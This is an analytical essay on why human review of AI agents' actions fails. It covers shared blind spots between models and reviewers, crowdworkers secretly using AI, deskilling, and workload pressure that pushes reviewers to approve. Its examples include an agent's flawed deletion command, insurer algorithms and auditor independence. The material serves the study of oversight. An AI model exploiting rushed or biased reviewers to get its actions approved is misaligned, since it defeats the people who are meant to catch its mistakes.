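Suppose the engineer asked an AI assistant two years ago how to find duplicate customers, and it suggested comparing email addresses. The suggestion worked, she wrote it into the documentation, and she now regards it as her own professional knowledge. Hiding the agent's answer from her today would not remove the assistant's earlier influence. Even if the assistant and the agent came from different companies, that might not help, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

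The same can happen to an organisation's standards. If an AI system drafts the shop's rule on what counts as a duplicate and a manager adopts it, the agent and every reviewer will apply that rule, so the log will show them in perfect agreement.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite several studies in which people who wrote with a language model produced texts that were more similar to each other and less varied in content. These studies don't show that people carry a model's mistakes into later work they do alone. Learning from AI can also improve people's skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with an AI aid for examining the bowel later had better quality measures than doctors trained conventionally, but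 the comparison involved only six doctors.

The evidence is stronger for a more direct kind of copying. Researchers and AI developers pay online workers to rate answers, label data and write comments, and some workers secretly get an AI model to do it. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written responses this way, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. The share who received them is probably higher, because others may have missed them or never looked. Earlier studies that they cite estimate that 30% to 40% of workers use language models to produce text. Nine of the researchers surveyed admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

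Most of the 44 who noticed the problem relied on clues such as an AI-like style or suspiciously fast work, and neither is conclusive. Six of them kept suspected AI responses in their data without marking them. Ratings and multiple-choice labels are even harder to check, because a label such as "safe" has no writing style to examine.

This matters whenever an organisation uses human labels to evaluate an AI system. Suppose the shop pays 20 outsiders to judge a sample of the agent's commands, and half of them paste each command into the same language model. If that model also treats one address as one customer, ten people will report the flawed command as safe. The shop will count ten independent opinions, but all ten come from one model, which may be closely related to the agent's. The shop also wouldn't know who had used a model, whereas the researchers in the labelling experiment by Schroeder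 and colleagues, where visible suggestions inflated GPT-4's score, knew who had seen the suggestions.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to detect this without knowing the right answers. The shop would first ask a language model to judge the commands itself. It would then take only the commands that the model called safe and compare each worker with the others:

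1. Count how often the worker agrees with a colleague about the same command.
2. Count how often the worker's answer for one command matches a colleague's answer for a different command.
3. Subtract the second rate from the first, then do the same for the commands that the model called unsafe.

A worker who copies the model says "safe" to every command in the first group, so she agrees with her colleagues as often about different commands as about the same one. Her score is therefore close to zero. Workers who read the commands will sometimes object to the same ones, which gives them a positive score. In effect, workers are paid only for what they add to the AI's answer.

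The method works as an outside check only if the shop's model resembles the one the workers use. It can also fail against someone who does the work honestly and then blends her answers with the AI's. Because it rewards agreement between people, it cannot expose a misconception they all share.

### Losing the skill to check

People who rarely do a task without AI may get worse at it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), using data from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI aid in late 2021. The aid marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel with a camera. After introducing it, the clinics used it on some days and switched it off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the aid was introduced with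 those done without AI in the three months after.

The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each. Before the change, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such drop in Norway. The 13 doctors in the study carried out 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so its percentages can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

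| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not part of the main comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had the aid. They seemed to keep part of the gain afterwards, but that part almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Three of the seven doctors had started with below-average rates and did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's rate.

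The Polish study was not randomised. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that a change in the mix of patients, the season or a longer trend could explain the drop, although it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss. Among its experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI had gone were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma were between 11% and 47% lower, so a moderate loss would fit both studies. Unlike the Norwegian doctors, the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without AI, and may have searched less thoroughly on unaided days out of habit, without losing any ability.

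Error independence depends on whether the doctors missed the same growths as the AI, which neither study tested. A reviewer who loses skill may miss more flaws of every kind, as a careless reviewer does. Her coincident-failure ratio could then improve even though more flaws escape. She might even lose the most skill in the tasks the AI does best, where it makes few mistakes for her to catch.

A reviewer who has lost the skill to judge an AI agent's commands without help has to rely on the agent's explanation or on a checking tool, and she adopts their mistakes. Regular unaided practice might prevent this, if her employer gives her time for it.

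### People share blind spots with each other too

One objection is that shared blind spots are not specific to AI. Human colleagues read the same textbooks and fall for the same tricks, yet organisations have long relied on them to check each other's work. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs that students wrote without AI shared a bug.

In Studdiford and Lupyan's study, 79% of people realised that coffee on the table would not get warmer when somebody turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% realised the same about stew on the table. Asking a second person, or even a tenth, would hardly have helped with the stew question.

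Wen's programming task gives a rougher measure. The evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other, but only at 0.49 with whether the program worked. If their mistakes had been unrelated, two evaluators' verdicts should have correlated at only about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). The evaluators probably missed the same bugs because they all tried a few simple tests.

People sometimes overlap less than AI models do in the flaws they notice. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts and language models listed the limitations of research papers on microbes and cancer. The experts generally named different, complementary limitations, while the models' lists were much more alike. People also spotted some errors that the models missed, including two faulty Venn diagrams and a wrong label in a table of results.

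But how similar people are to each other doesn't determine how well one of them can check a particular system. If every engineer at the shop is bad at spotting time-zone errors but the agent never makes any, their shared weakness does no harm. If the engineers have very different strengths but all identify customers by email address, their differences don't help them check the deletion command. In both cases, the shop needs to know how often a particular reviewer misses the errors this agent makes.

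A belief that most people hold will appear in a great deal of training text, and raters who hold it will approve answers that repeat it. A model is therefore most likely to share widespread misconceptions with its reviewer, and a reviewer whose mistakes are unusual may be more useful than her general test scores suggest. If a shop asked ten engineers how to recognise a duplicate customer and nine wrote "same email address", the tenth should probably review its AI agent's request about duplicate records.

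## Pressure inside organisations to approve

Suppose the shop gives the request to that tenth engineer. She suspects that the command would delete the records of people who share a family address, but she isn't certain. The developer needs the clean-up finished by Friday, and forty more requests are waiting. She can protect the families only if she acts on what she knows, and rejecting the command may cause her more trouble than approving it.

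### How an employer can favour approval without ordering it

An employer can tell reviewers to be careful and still push them towards approval through ordinary decisions about workload, targets and paperwork.

An engineer who receives sixty requests in an eight-hour day has eight minutes to review each. If a proper check takes twelve minutes, she can finish only forty, and the backlog grows by twenty a day. By the end of the week a hundred requests are overdue, unless she checks less thoroughly or approves some unread. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, told the Financial Times (2025) that human oversight of algorithms can fail because of tight schedules and heavy caseloads.

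If the shop also counts the requests she closes, an approval counts at once, but a rejected command often comes back revised and she has to read it again. She may also have to explain the rejection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green discusses rules that require staff to justify in writing any decision to override an algorithm. The UK data regulator also asks for such records. They help an organisation find faults in its system, but they make refusing slower than approving if approvals need no reasons.

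If the manager who writes a reviewer's appraisal also brought in the agent, every command she rejects counts against his project. She would probably still reject an obviously dangerous command, but she might approve a doubtful one.

In the opinion piece *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, social psychologist Spatola (2026) argues that time pressure, performance incentives and hierarchy can make it rational for officials to rely on an AI system. If he is right, warning officials about automation bias will not help much, because they have correctly understood what their employer rewards.

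### When refusing pays

A simple model shows how these pressures change the reviewer's decision. Suppose a wrong approval costs the engineer A, in blame and repair work, and a wrong refusal costs her B, in complaints and lost time. She thinks the command will do harm with probability p. If she approves it, her expected cost is p × A. If she refuses, it is (1 − p) × B. Refusing is cheaper for her when:

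p > B / (A + B)

With B = 1 and A = 9, she should refuse any command with more than a 10% chance of doing harm. If the shop's own costs are in the same proportion, it would want her to use this threshold too.

However, a wrong approval harms her only if somebody connects the damage to her decision, and the families may complain too late for that. If the shop traces only one harmful approval in five back to her, her expected loss from approving falls to p × A / 5, and the threshold rises to 1 / (1.8 + 1), or about 36%. She would then gain by approving a command she thought had a 30% chance of deleting real customers.

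Paperwork raises the threshold further, because she has to do it even when her refusal is correct. The table includes an assumed extra penalty of 0.5 for each refusal.

| The engineer's situation | She refuses if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| The shop traces every harmful approval to her | 10% |
| The same, with paperwork for each refusal | 15% |
| The shop traces one harmful approval in five | 36% |
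| The same, with paperwork for each refusal | 54% |

In the last row, she would approve a command that she thought was as likely as not to do harm.

The same consequences determine whether she looks for problems at all. If one command in fifty is harmful, the chance of harm before she reads anything is 2%, below every threshold in the table. Suppose a careful check always finds the problem and she faces no penalty for a correct refusal. The check then spares her an average of 2% × 9, or 0.18 units. If one unit is an hour of her time, she benefits from checking only if it takes less than about 11 minutes. When the shop traces only one harmful approval in five, that limit falls to about two minutes.

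Real reviewers do not calculate like this, and many care about customers even when no one would blame them. That concern has the same effect as a higher A, and tracing does not change it. Researchers have tested incentives more directly on auditors, while the evidence on people who review AI comes mostly from workplaces.

### A software company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company after its chief technology officer set a target in June 2025. Staff were to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it adds the change to the code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

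The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had roughly tripled since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
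| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person approved it without commenting | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If reviewers had read everything as carefully as before, and the code had needed comments as often, the number of reviews with comments should have doubled too. An approval without comment may still follow a careful reading, since good code needs none. The AI tools may have raised some of the problems first, and reviewers may also have approved some changes out of habit, as people can after a long run of sound proposals.

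The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. He et al. take these findings as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The revert rate is weaker evidence that review still worked, because a revert appears in the data only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and chooses to undo that change. He and colleagues point out that the rate does not capture defects, incidents or code that becomes harder to maintain. At the shop, staff would probably respond to the families' complaints by restoring records from a backup. They could do that without reverting any code, so a manager who watched only the revert rate would see nothing wrong.

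Reviewers did not seem to go easier on AI-written code. Among changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those written by AI were about as likely as others to receive a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. This suggests that the volume of work reduced human review more than any special trust in AI did. The researchers had no comparable company without a target, so they cannot say how much of the change in reviewing the target caused.

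*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but the gap vanished when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. For contributors who later ran fleets of agents, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, and it then fell below 30%.

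### An algorithm's estimate as a staff target

Pressure to agree with a system can be pressure to refuse a request. In two cases from American health insurance, staff who accepted the system's answer helped to refuse payment for patients' care.

Medicare Advantage is a publicly funded scheme in which private insurers cover older Americans and people with disabilities. NaviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, manages nursing-home care for such plans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long each patient will need to stay by comparing them with a database of six million others. Case managers run the algorithm, gather the medical records and recommend either more care or an end to payment, and a company doctor then makes the decision.

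Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, reviewed internal documents that set targets for the case managers. In 2022, case managers had to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted. In 2023, the limit fell to less than 1%. The company calculated the figure across all of a case manager's patients, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay for less than 101 days in total.

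This target did not oblige anyone to accept the algorithm's estimate for a particular patient, but it left almost no room for patients to stay longer overall than the algorithm estimated. If a case manager gave one of those ten patients five extra days, the other nine would have to leave a combined four days early to meet the target.

A NaviHealth spokesperson discussed the target with the reporters, so its existence is well established, but how managers used it is in dispute. Three former case managers described intense pressure to meet it. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company had fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late, which she blamed on her caseload. Another case manager, who had 27 patients and had 40 during one recent week, said it was impossible to handle them all properly.

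UnitedHealth said that NaviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor gives employees incentives to do so, and that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria. According to the spokesperson, the 1% figure was one of several measures, and missing it led supervisors to look into the reasons. Healthcare Dive reports that patients sued over the algorithm in Minnesota and that UnitedHealth says the lawsuit has no merit.

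In one of the cases that Ross and Herman describe, the algorithm predicted in 2020 that Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, would need 15 days in a nursing home. UnitedHealth stopped paying shortly after the 15 days, although she still could not put weight on the leg. Her family appealed to the insurer and then to an outside review organisation, whose reviewers did not work for UnitedHealth, and lost both times. In November, a judge ruled that UnitedHealth had given no good reason to deny the care and should pay in full.

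A single case cannot show how often the target deprived patients of care they needed. According to a report quoted in testimony to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2025), UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The report links the rise to the algorithm. But the targets in STAT's documents can hardly have caused it, since the earliest of these dates from 2022.

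### Minutes and seconds at Cigna

The second case concerns Cigna, another large insurer. In March 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on a Cigna program called PXDX, which compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses that justified it. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, a company doctor signed the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files.

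Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the program was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said, without elaborating, that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. According to Cigna, these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care. The Hospitalist describes a lawsuit alleging that Cigna failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly, as California requires.

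According to one of the documents, only an estimated 5% of patients would appeal against a PXDX denial. If wrong denials came back to the doctor at that rate, the threshold in the earlier model would be 69% instead of 10%, so a doctor could gain by signing a denial that she thought was more likely than not to be wrong. Appeals are even rarer across the industry. PBS News Hour reports that Americans appealed against about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021, which would put the threshold at 98%. Patients with a strong case may appeal more often than others, but a successful appeal may never reach the doctor who signed.

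According to ProPublica, the chair of a congressional committee noted in a letter to Cigna that patients in its Medicare Advantage plans appealed against about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. The error rate among all refusals is probably lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

Cigna also tracked the pace of doctors who reviewed cases individually. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes one of them, Debby Day, who reviewed cases that nurses had marked for denial. Because the recommendations came from nurses, her experience is evidence about time pressure and not about AI. But like the shop's engineer, she received a recommendation that she could accept in moments, with the wording of the denial already prepared.

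Each month, Cigna shared a spreadsheet with more than 70 doctors, listing a "handle time" of four minutes for a request to authorise treatment in advance. Day checked medical records and research, worked more slowly than most, and caught serious mistakes. In one case, a nurse had recommended refusing a neck scan as unnecessary, when the injury was to the hip and the patient needed the scan. In October 2020, the company put Day on an improvement plan that required a productivity score of at least 70% and warned that she could lose her job.

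Cigna said the handle time was the average time its doctors took, whereas Day and others understood it as a limit. The company said it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing, though managers might speak to a doctor whose figures were far from the norm. It denied any link between pay and handle times, but in a 2019 email Day's manager had told her that case volume was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna described Day as a disgruntled former employee and said an internal inquiry had found no wrongdoing.

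Cigna also objected that pressure for speed could not explain denials, because approving every claim would be quicker still. Day and another former doctor at the company said denying was quicker, because they only had to paste in a denial that was already drafted, while approving meant disagreeing with the nurse. If they are right, time pressure favours whichever answer somebody else has already prepared, which for a reviewer of an AI agent is nearly always approval.

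Pressure can also come from a firm's contracts. ProPublica found that EviCore, a Cigna subsidiary that reviews treatment requests for many insurers, earns more under some of its contracts the more it cuts spending. A doctor there might have a fixed salary and a reasonable caseload but still work for a firm that gains from refusals.

### Who takes the blame

If something goes wrong after an approval, the log shows who approved it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect its passengers. Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system takes the moral and legal blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, and that this protects the technology and the people behind it.

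One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators relied on another reading, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but designers had left them without the gauge, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with a clogged filter. The operators had also overridden automatic safety equipment that was working correctly, so the accident does not support refusing a machine's answer as a matter of principle.

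In the model, more blame for a wrong approval means a higher A, which should make the engineer refuse more often. If A rose from 9 to 99, she would refuse any command with more than a 1% chance of harm, and the shop would lose much useful work. But she may be able to excuse a wrong approval by pointing out that the agent's tests had passed, while she alone would be blamed for a wrong refusal. Fear of blame can therefore push her towards either refusing or approving, and it doesn't help her tell good commands from bad ones.

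If the shop blames the engineer for the missing families, the manager who allowed eight minutes per request faces few consequences. He then has less reason to hire a second reviewer or to restrict what the agent can do.

Green makes a similar argument about governments. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies assign them, so the policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms without fixing them. An agency that would otherwise have to defend its algorithm can point to the official who makes the final decision. This shifts responsibility to the staff who use the system, and away from the leaders who chose it and the company that sold it. Green cites a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a mistaken face-recognition match, where blame fell more on the officers' investigation than on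 the decision to use the software.

He proposes instead that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would be able to examine and reject that case. This would shift some of the burden from the reviewer to the people who decide her workload.

Even a rushed reviewer catches some mistakes, and having one makes matters worse only if it gives the agency false confidence. Green's argument is therefore not a reason for an agency to keep a faulty algorithm and remove its reviewers.

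### The case for speed

Slow reviews and wrongful refusals do harm too. Cigna points out that requests to authorise treatment in advance are often urgent, and a patient whose approval arrives too late may be no better off than one whose insurer refused. An engineer who spends two hours on one command keeps every other request waiting. If the agent proposes a fix for a security hole that attackers are already using, wrongly refusing it could cost the shop four times as much as wrongly approving it. The shop would then want her to approve the fix unless she thought it had more than an 80% chance of doing harm.

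Insurers also have good reasons to refuse some claims. They told ProPublica that their medical directors steer patients away from unnecessary or risky care. At Cigna, Day noticed doctors prescribing an expensive immune treatment to patients for whom it made no medical sense. She wrote a policy against the practice, which she says saved millions of dollars. Nursing homes had long earned more by keeping patients longer than necessary, and many experts believe that such patients often do better at home. A tool that predicts when patients can leave could help them, provided that staff were free to disagree with it.

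Careful review is also expensive. Alan Muney, who helped create PXDX, told ProPublica that reviewing each of its denials by hand would require many more doctors. Former executives said that processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims without reviewing them.

An employer can therefore reasonably measure how fast reviewers work, but it also needs to measure how often they are wrong. Day said she and others had asked how often patients won appeals against the medical directors' decisions, and that nobody would tell them. If her decisions were overturned on appeal less often than her faster colleagues' decisions, Cigna could have weighed the mistakes she prevented against the extra minutes she took. If they were not, her managers had a reason to ask her to speed up.

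## What financial auditing shows about independence

Financial auditors faced pressure to approve company accounts long before anyone reviewed AI systems. A company's managers prepare its accounts and an outside auditor decides whether investors can rely on them, but the company pays the auditor. Researchers have studied how this arrangement affects auditors' judgement, and one large experiment tested what happened when someone other than the company chose and paid them. AI companies have recently begun to let in outside assessors, which raises the same questions about who pays them and what they may publish.

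### Who hires and pays an auditor

US law requires publicly traded companies to pay an independent outside firm to audit their financial reports. The auditor confirms that the reports follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the common rules for American accounts, or states where they don't. Investors, lenders and employees rely on the auditor's opinion. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) that independence is the only reason to hire outside auditors, because companies already have internal ones.

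The main concern about auditors' independence was that managers could hire and fire the auditor who checked their accounts. Companies were more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Some audit firms also charged a low price to win a client, hoping to earn more later through higher fees or other services. The arrangement would be similar if an AI agent's project team chose the engineer who approved the agent's requests and could choose another after a refusal.

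This gives auditors a reason to please managers, but does not prove that they do. Moore and colleagues concede that there is only indirect evidence on whether the power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality. Credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, allow a more direct comparison because some agencies charge the borrower and others charge investors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research that compared how one agency of each kind rated the same companies. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged borrowers probably had more business at stake.

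### The five threats

The accounting profession's international code of ethics lists five threats to independence. Auditors who face one must remove it, reduce it to an acceptable level, or turn down the work. Each of the five threats has a counterpart in the review of an AI agent.

| Threat | In a financial audit | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor would lose a valuable client by objecting | The engineer would lose her bonus if the clean-up finished late |
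| Self-review | The auditor's firm helped to prepare the accounts it is checking | The engineer wrote the documentation that the agent followed |
| Advocacy | The auditor has argued the company's case in a dispute | The engineer persuaded the shop to buy the agent and recommends it to other departments |
| Familiarity | The auditor has worked with the same managers for many years | The engineer is a close friend of the developer who needs the command |
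| Intimidation | The managers threaten to replace the auditor | The project lead warns the engineer that another refusal will cost her her place on the team |

Most of the five threats give a reviewer a reason not to object, so the list mainly concerns organisational independence. Self-review also affects error independence, because a person who has made a mistake may repeat it when checking the work. But an outside consultant who had learnt the email rule from the same textbook as the engineer would face none of the five threats and still share the engineer's blind spot.

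### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, soon after cutting the profits reported in its past accounts by $650 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the original accounts. Employees had moved between the two firms, which made it harder for the auditors to treat Enron's managers as outsiders. Andersen had an internal group to hold its auditors to professional standards. According to Moore and colleagues, the firm's leaders overruled this group's recommendations on Enron, so at least some people at Andersen had the necessary judgement but lacked the authority to act on it.

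A court convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Andersen had also audited WorldCom, which revised its profits down by $9 billion, and Waste Management, which had overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years. The problem extended beyond Andersen. PricewaterhouseCoopers, another large auditor, settled fraud charges over its audit of the manufacturer Tyco.

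The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had tried to strengthen the rules shortly before Enron's collapse. In June 2000 it proposed to ban auditors from selling several other services to the companies they audited. The large accounting firms lobbied hard against the plan, and members of Congress pressed the SEC to weaken it. The final rule, which took effect in February 2001, restricted some services and required most companies to disclose information about the services they bought from their auditors.

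After the scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which went further:

- A new oversight board sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them.
- Auditors may no longer sell many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. They may still sell tax services, and the board can grant exemptions.
- The partner in charge of an audit must change every five years, but the audit firm can stay.
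- A committee of independent directors appoints the auditor instead of the managers, though the company still pays.
- The chief executive and the finance chief answer personally for the accounts.

Moore and colleagues concluded that the legal provisions meant to make auditors more independent did more to make them look independent than to make them so. They thought lawmakers had misunderstood how conflicts of interest affect people.

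### An experiment with professional auditors

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether auditors judge the same accounts differently depending on who has hired them. They recruited 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, though nine of the auditors later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer.

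In one case, a media company pays $200 million for an American football team that loses money every year and owes $12 million more than it owns. The company records $212 million, the difference between the price and the team's net worth, as an asset called goodwill. Some board members point out that the team will probably never produce any income. The auditor has to say whether the accounting is acceptable.

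Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor. The other half read that they were working for a potential outside investor. The first group approved 29% of the accounts and the second 21%.

The auditors had no real client to please and nothing to gain. They also had reason to be strict, because all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". A real client with real fees might therefore influence auditors more. But the difference was only moderately significant (a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time), so the experiment needs repeating. It also cannot show which group was right, because the cases had no agreed answers. The auditors who worked for the investor may have been too strict.

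The researchers also varied the order of the questions. Some auditors worked out their own figures before deciding whether to accept the company's, while others judged the company's accounts first. The order had no detectable effect on the approval rate or on how much it mattered who had hired the auditors. The researchers had expected that it might, because earlier research had suggested that people are more willing to endorse someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves.

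A judge-first procedure can protect the engineer from the agent's answer, but this result suggests it may not protect her from a bias she already has. An auditor who knows from the start who hired her may favour the client when she works out her own figures, and the engineer could similarly favour her project team before she sees any command. However, the experiment had only 130 auditors and could have missed a modest benefit from judging first.

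### Biased judgements in private

An auditor might know that a client's accounts are doubtful and approve them anyway. Moore and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out whether people believe their own biased judgements. Each experiment used 112 members of the public instead of auditors. Participants worked in groups of four, playing the buyer and seller of a small internet company and an adviser to each. Everyone read the same description of the company.

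The advisers first gave their clients an opinion that both sides could see. They then wrote down an estimate of the company's value that only the researchers saw. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an adviser earned an extra $3 if the private estimate was within $3 million of that.

Even so, the sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The researchers had paid some advisers a fixed fee, some according to their client's result, and some a small sum with the prospect of more from the client. The private estimates did not differ significantly between these arrangements. In the other experiment, all advisers received a fixed fee, and the two sides still differed by more than $5 million. Whether advisers had chatted with their clients or never met them made no significant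 difference.

The advisers suspected that they were biased but badly underestimated how much. In the first of these two experiments, the buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the second, 57% of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of that figure, but only 25% were.

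Moore and colleagues conclude that the advisers believed their own figures. The researchers acknowledge that the advisers may also have wanted to be consistent with what they had just said in public. Each pay arrangement covered only about 19 advisers, too few to rule out an effect of money. The participants also didn't face the risk of a lawsuit or a ruined reputation, which might make a professional more careful.

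If the result holds for reviewers, a fixed salary will not be enough to make the engineer independent of her own project team. She might also sincerely say in an anonymous survey that nobody influences her decisions.

### The argument about unconscious bias

In 2006, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues had used earlier evidence of this kind to build a theory of "moral seduction", in which professionals slide into biased judgements too gradually to notice. People look harder for faults in evidence they dislike, and auditors spend their days with managers who would welcome a good report but never meet most of the investors whom a false one would harm.

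Approving one questionable practice also makes it harder to object to the next. In the article's example, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass in the first year. In the second year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. By the third year the auditor is approving a clear violation, and by the fourth the auditor and the client are hiding it together. Similarly, an engineer who approved a slightly careless deletion last month may find it awkward to reject a similar one today.

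Under this theory, fines and prison sentences deter people who know they are doing wrong, but an auditor who sincerely believes a biased judgement has no reason to change it. Lawsuits are also uncertain and years away, while a client's anger is immediate. Moore and colleagues therefore wanted to remove the conflicts of interest themselves, for instance by making companies change audit firms on a fixed schedule.

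Nelson (2006), in *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing*, replied that they had paid too little attention to how the reforms changed the behaviour of audited companies as well as auditors. This matters because, in the formula for the escape rate, bad accounts reach investors only if managers produce them and the auditor misses them. If personal liability makes finance chiefs more honest, fewer bad accounts will reach investors, even if auditors remain just as biased. Nelson wanted more research on the reforms before Congress added others.

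Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform. They added that the auditing industry had used arguments like Nelson's to protect a profitable system.

The two sides disagreed mostly about what to do while the evidence was incomplete. Experiments on bias cannot show how well a law works, so Nelson had a point. But waiting for proof keeps the existing arrangement in place, and the auditors who benefited from it had opposed stricter rules before.

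### Consulting fees and changing auditors

Two remedies have attracted particular attention. One limits what else auditors can sell to their clients, and the other makes auditors leave a client after some years. The evidence for both is mixed.

By 1999, the largest accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits from services other than auditing. An auditor with a large consulting contract had more to lose by offending the client. In a 2006 review, Moore and colleagues cite three studies in which high consulting fees seemed to bias auditors' judgement, and six others to show that this conclusion is controversial.

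The question is hard to settle from company records because a company that buys a lot of consulting may also have unusually complicated accounts, which would produce more errors even with an unbiased auditor. Moore and colleagues say it is hard to blame a particular bad audit on consulting, just as it is hard to prove that smoking caused a particular person's cancer. Accountants also argue that they can audit a client better when they know its business well from consulting. A developer who helped build the shop's agent could make the same argument for reviewing its commands, but it would support the developer's competence and not their independence.

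Moore and colleagues cite several studies which found that auditors' independence and decisions got worse the longer they worked with a client. Three former chairmen of the SEC testified in favour of making companies change audit firms, but Congress required only a new lead partner. Changing firms also has a drawback, because the new auditors have to learn the business from the beginning and may miss something their predecessors would have recognised as odd.

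### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues changed the rules for real auditors, whereas most studies of auditors either ask people to imagine a client or compare companies that differ in many ways. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution had to hire a private firm every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

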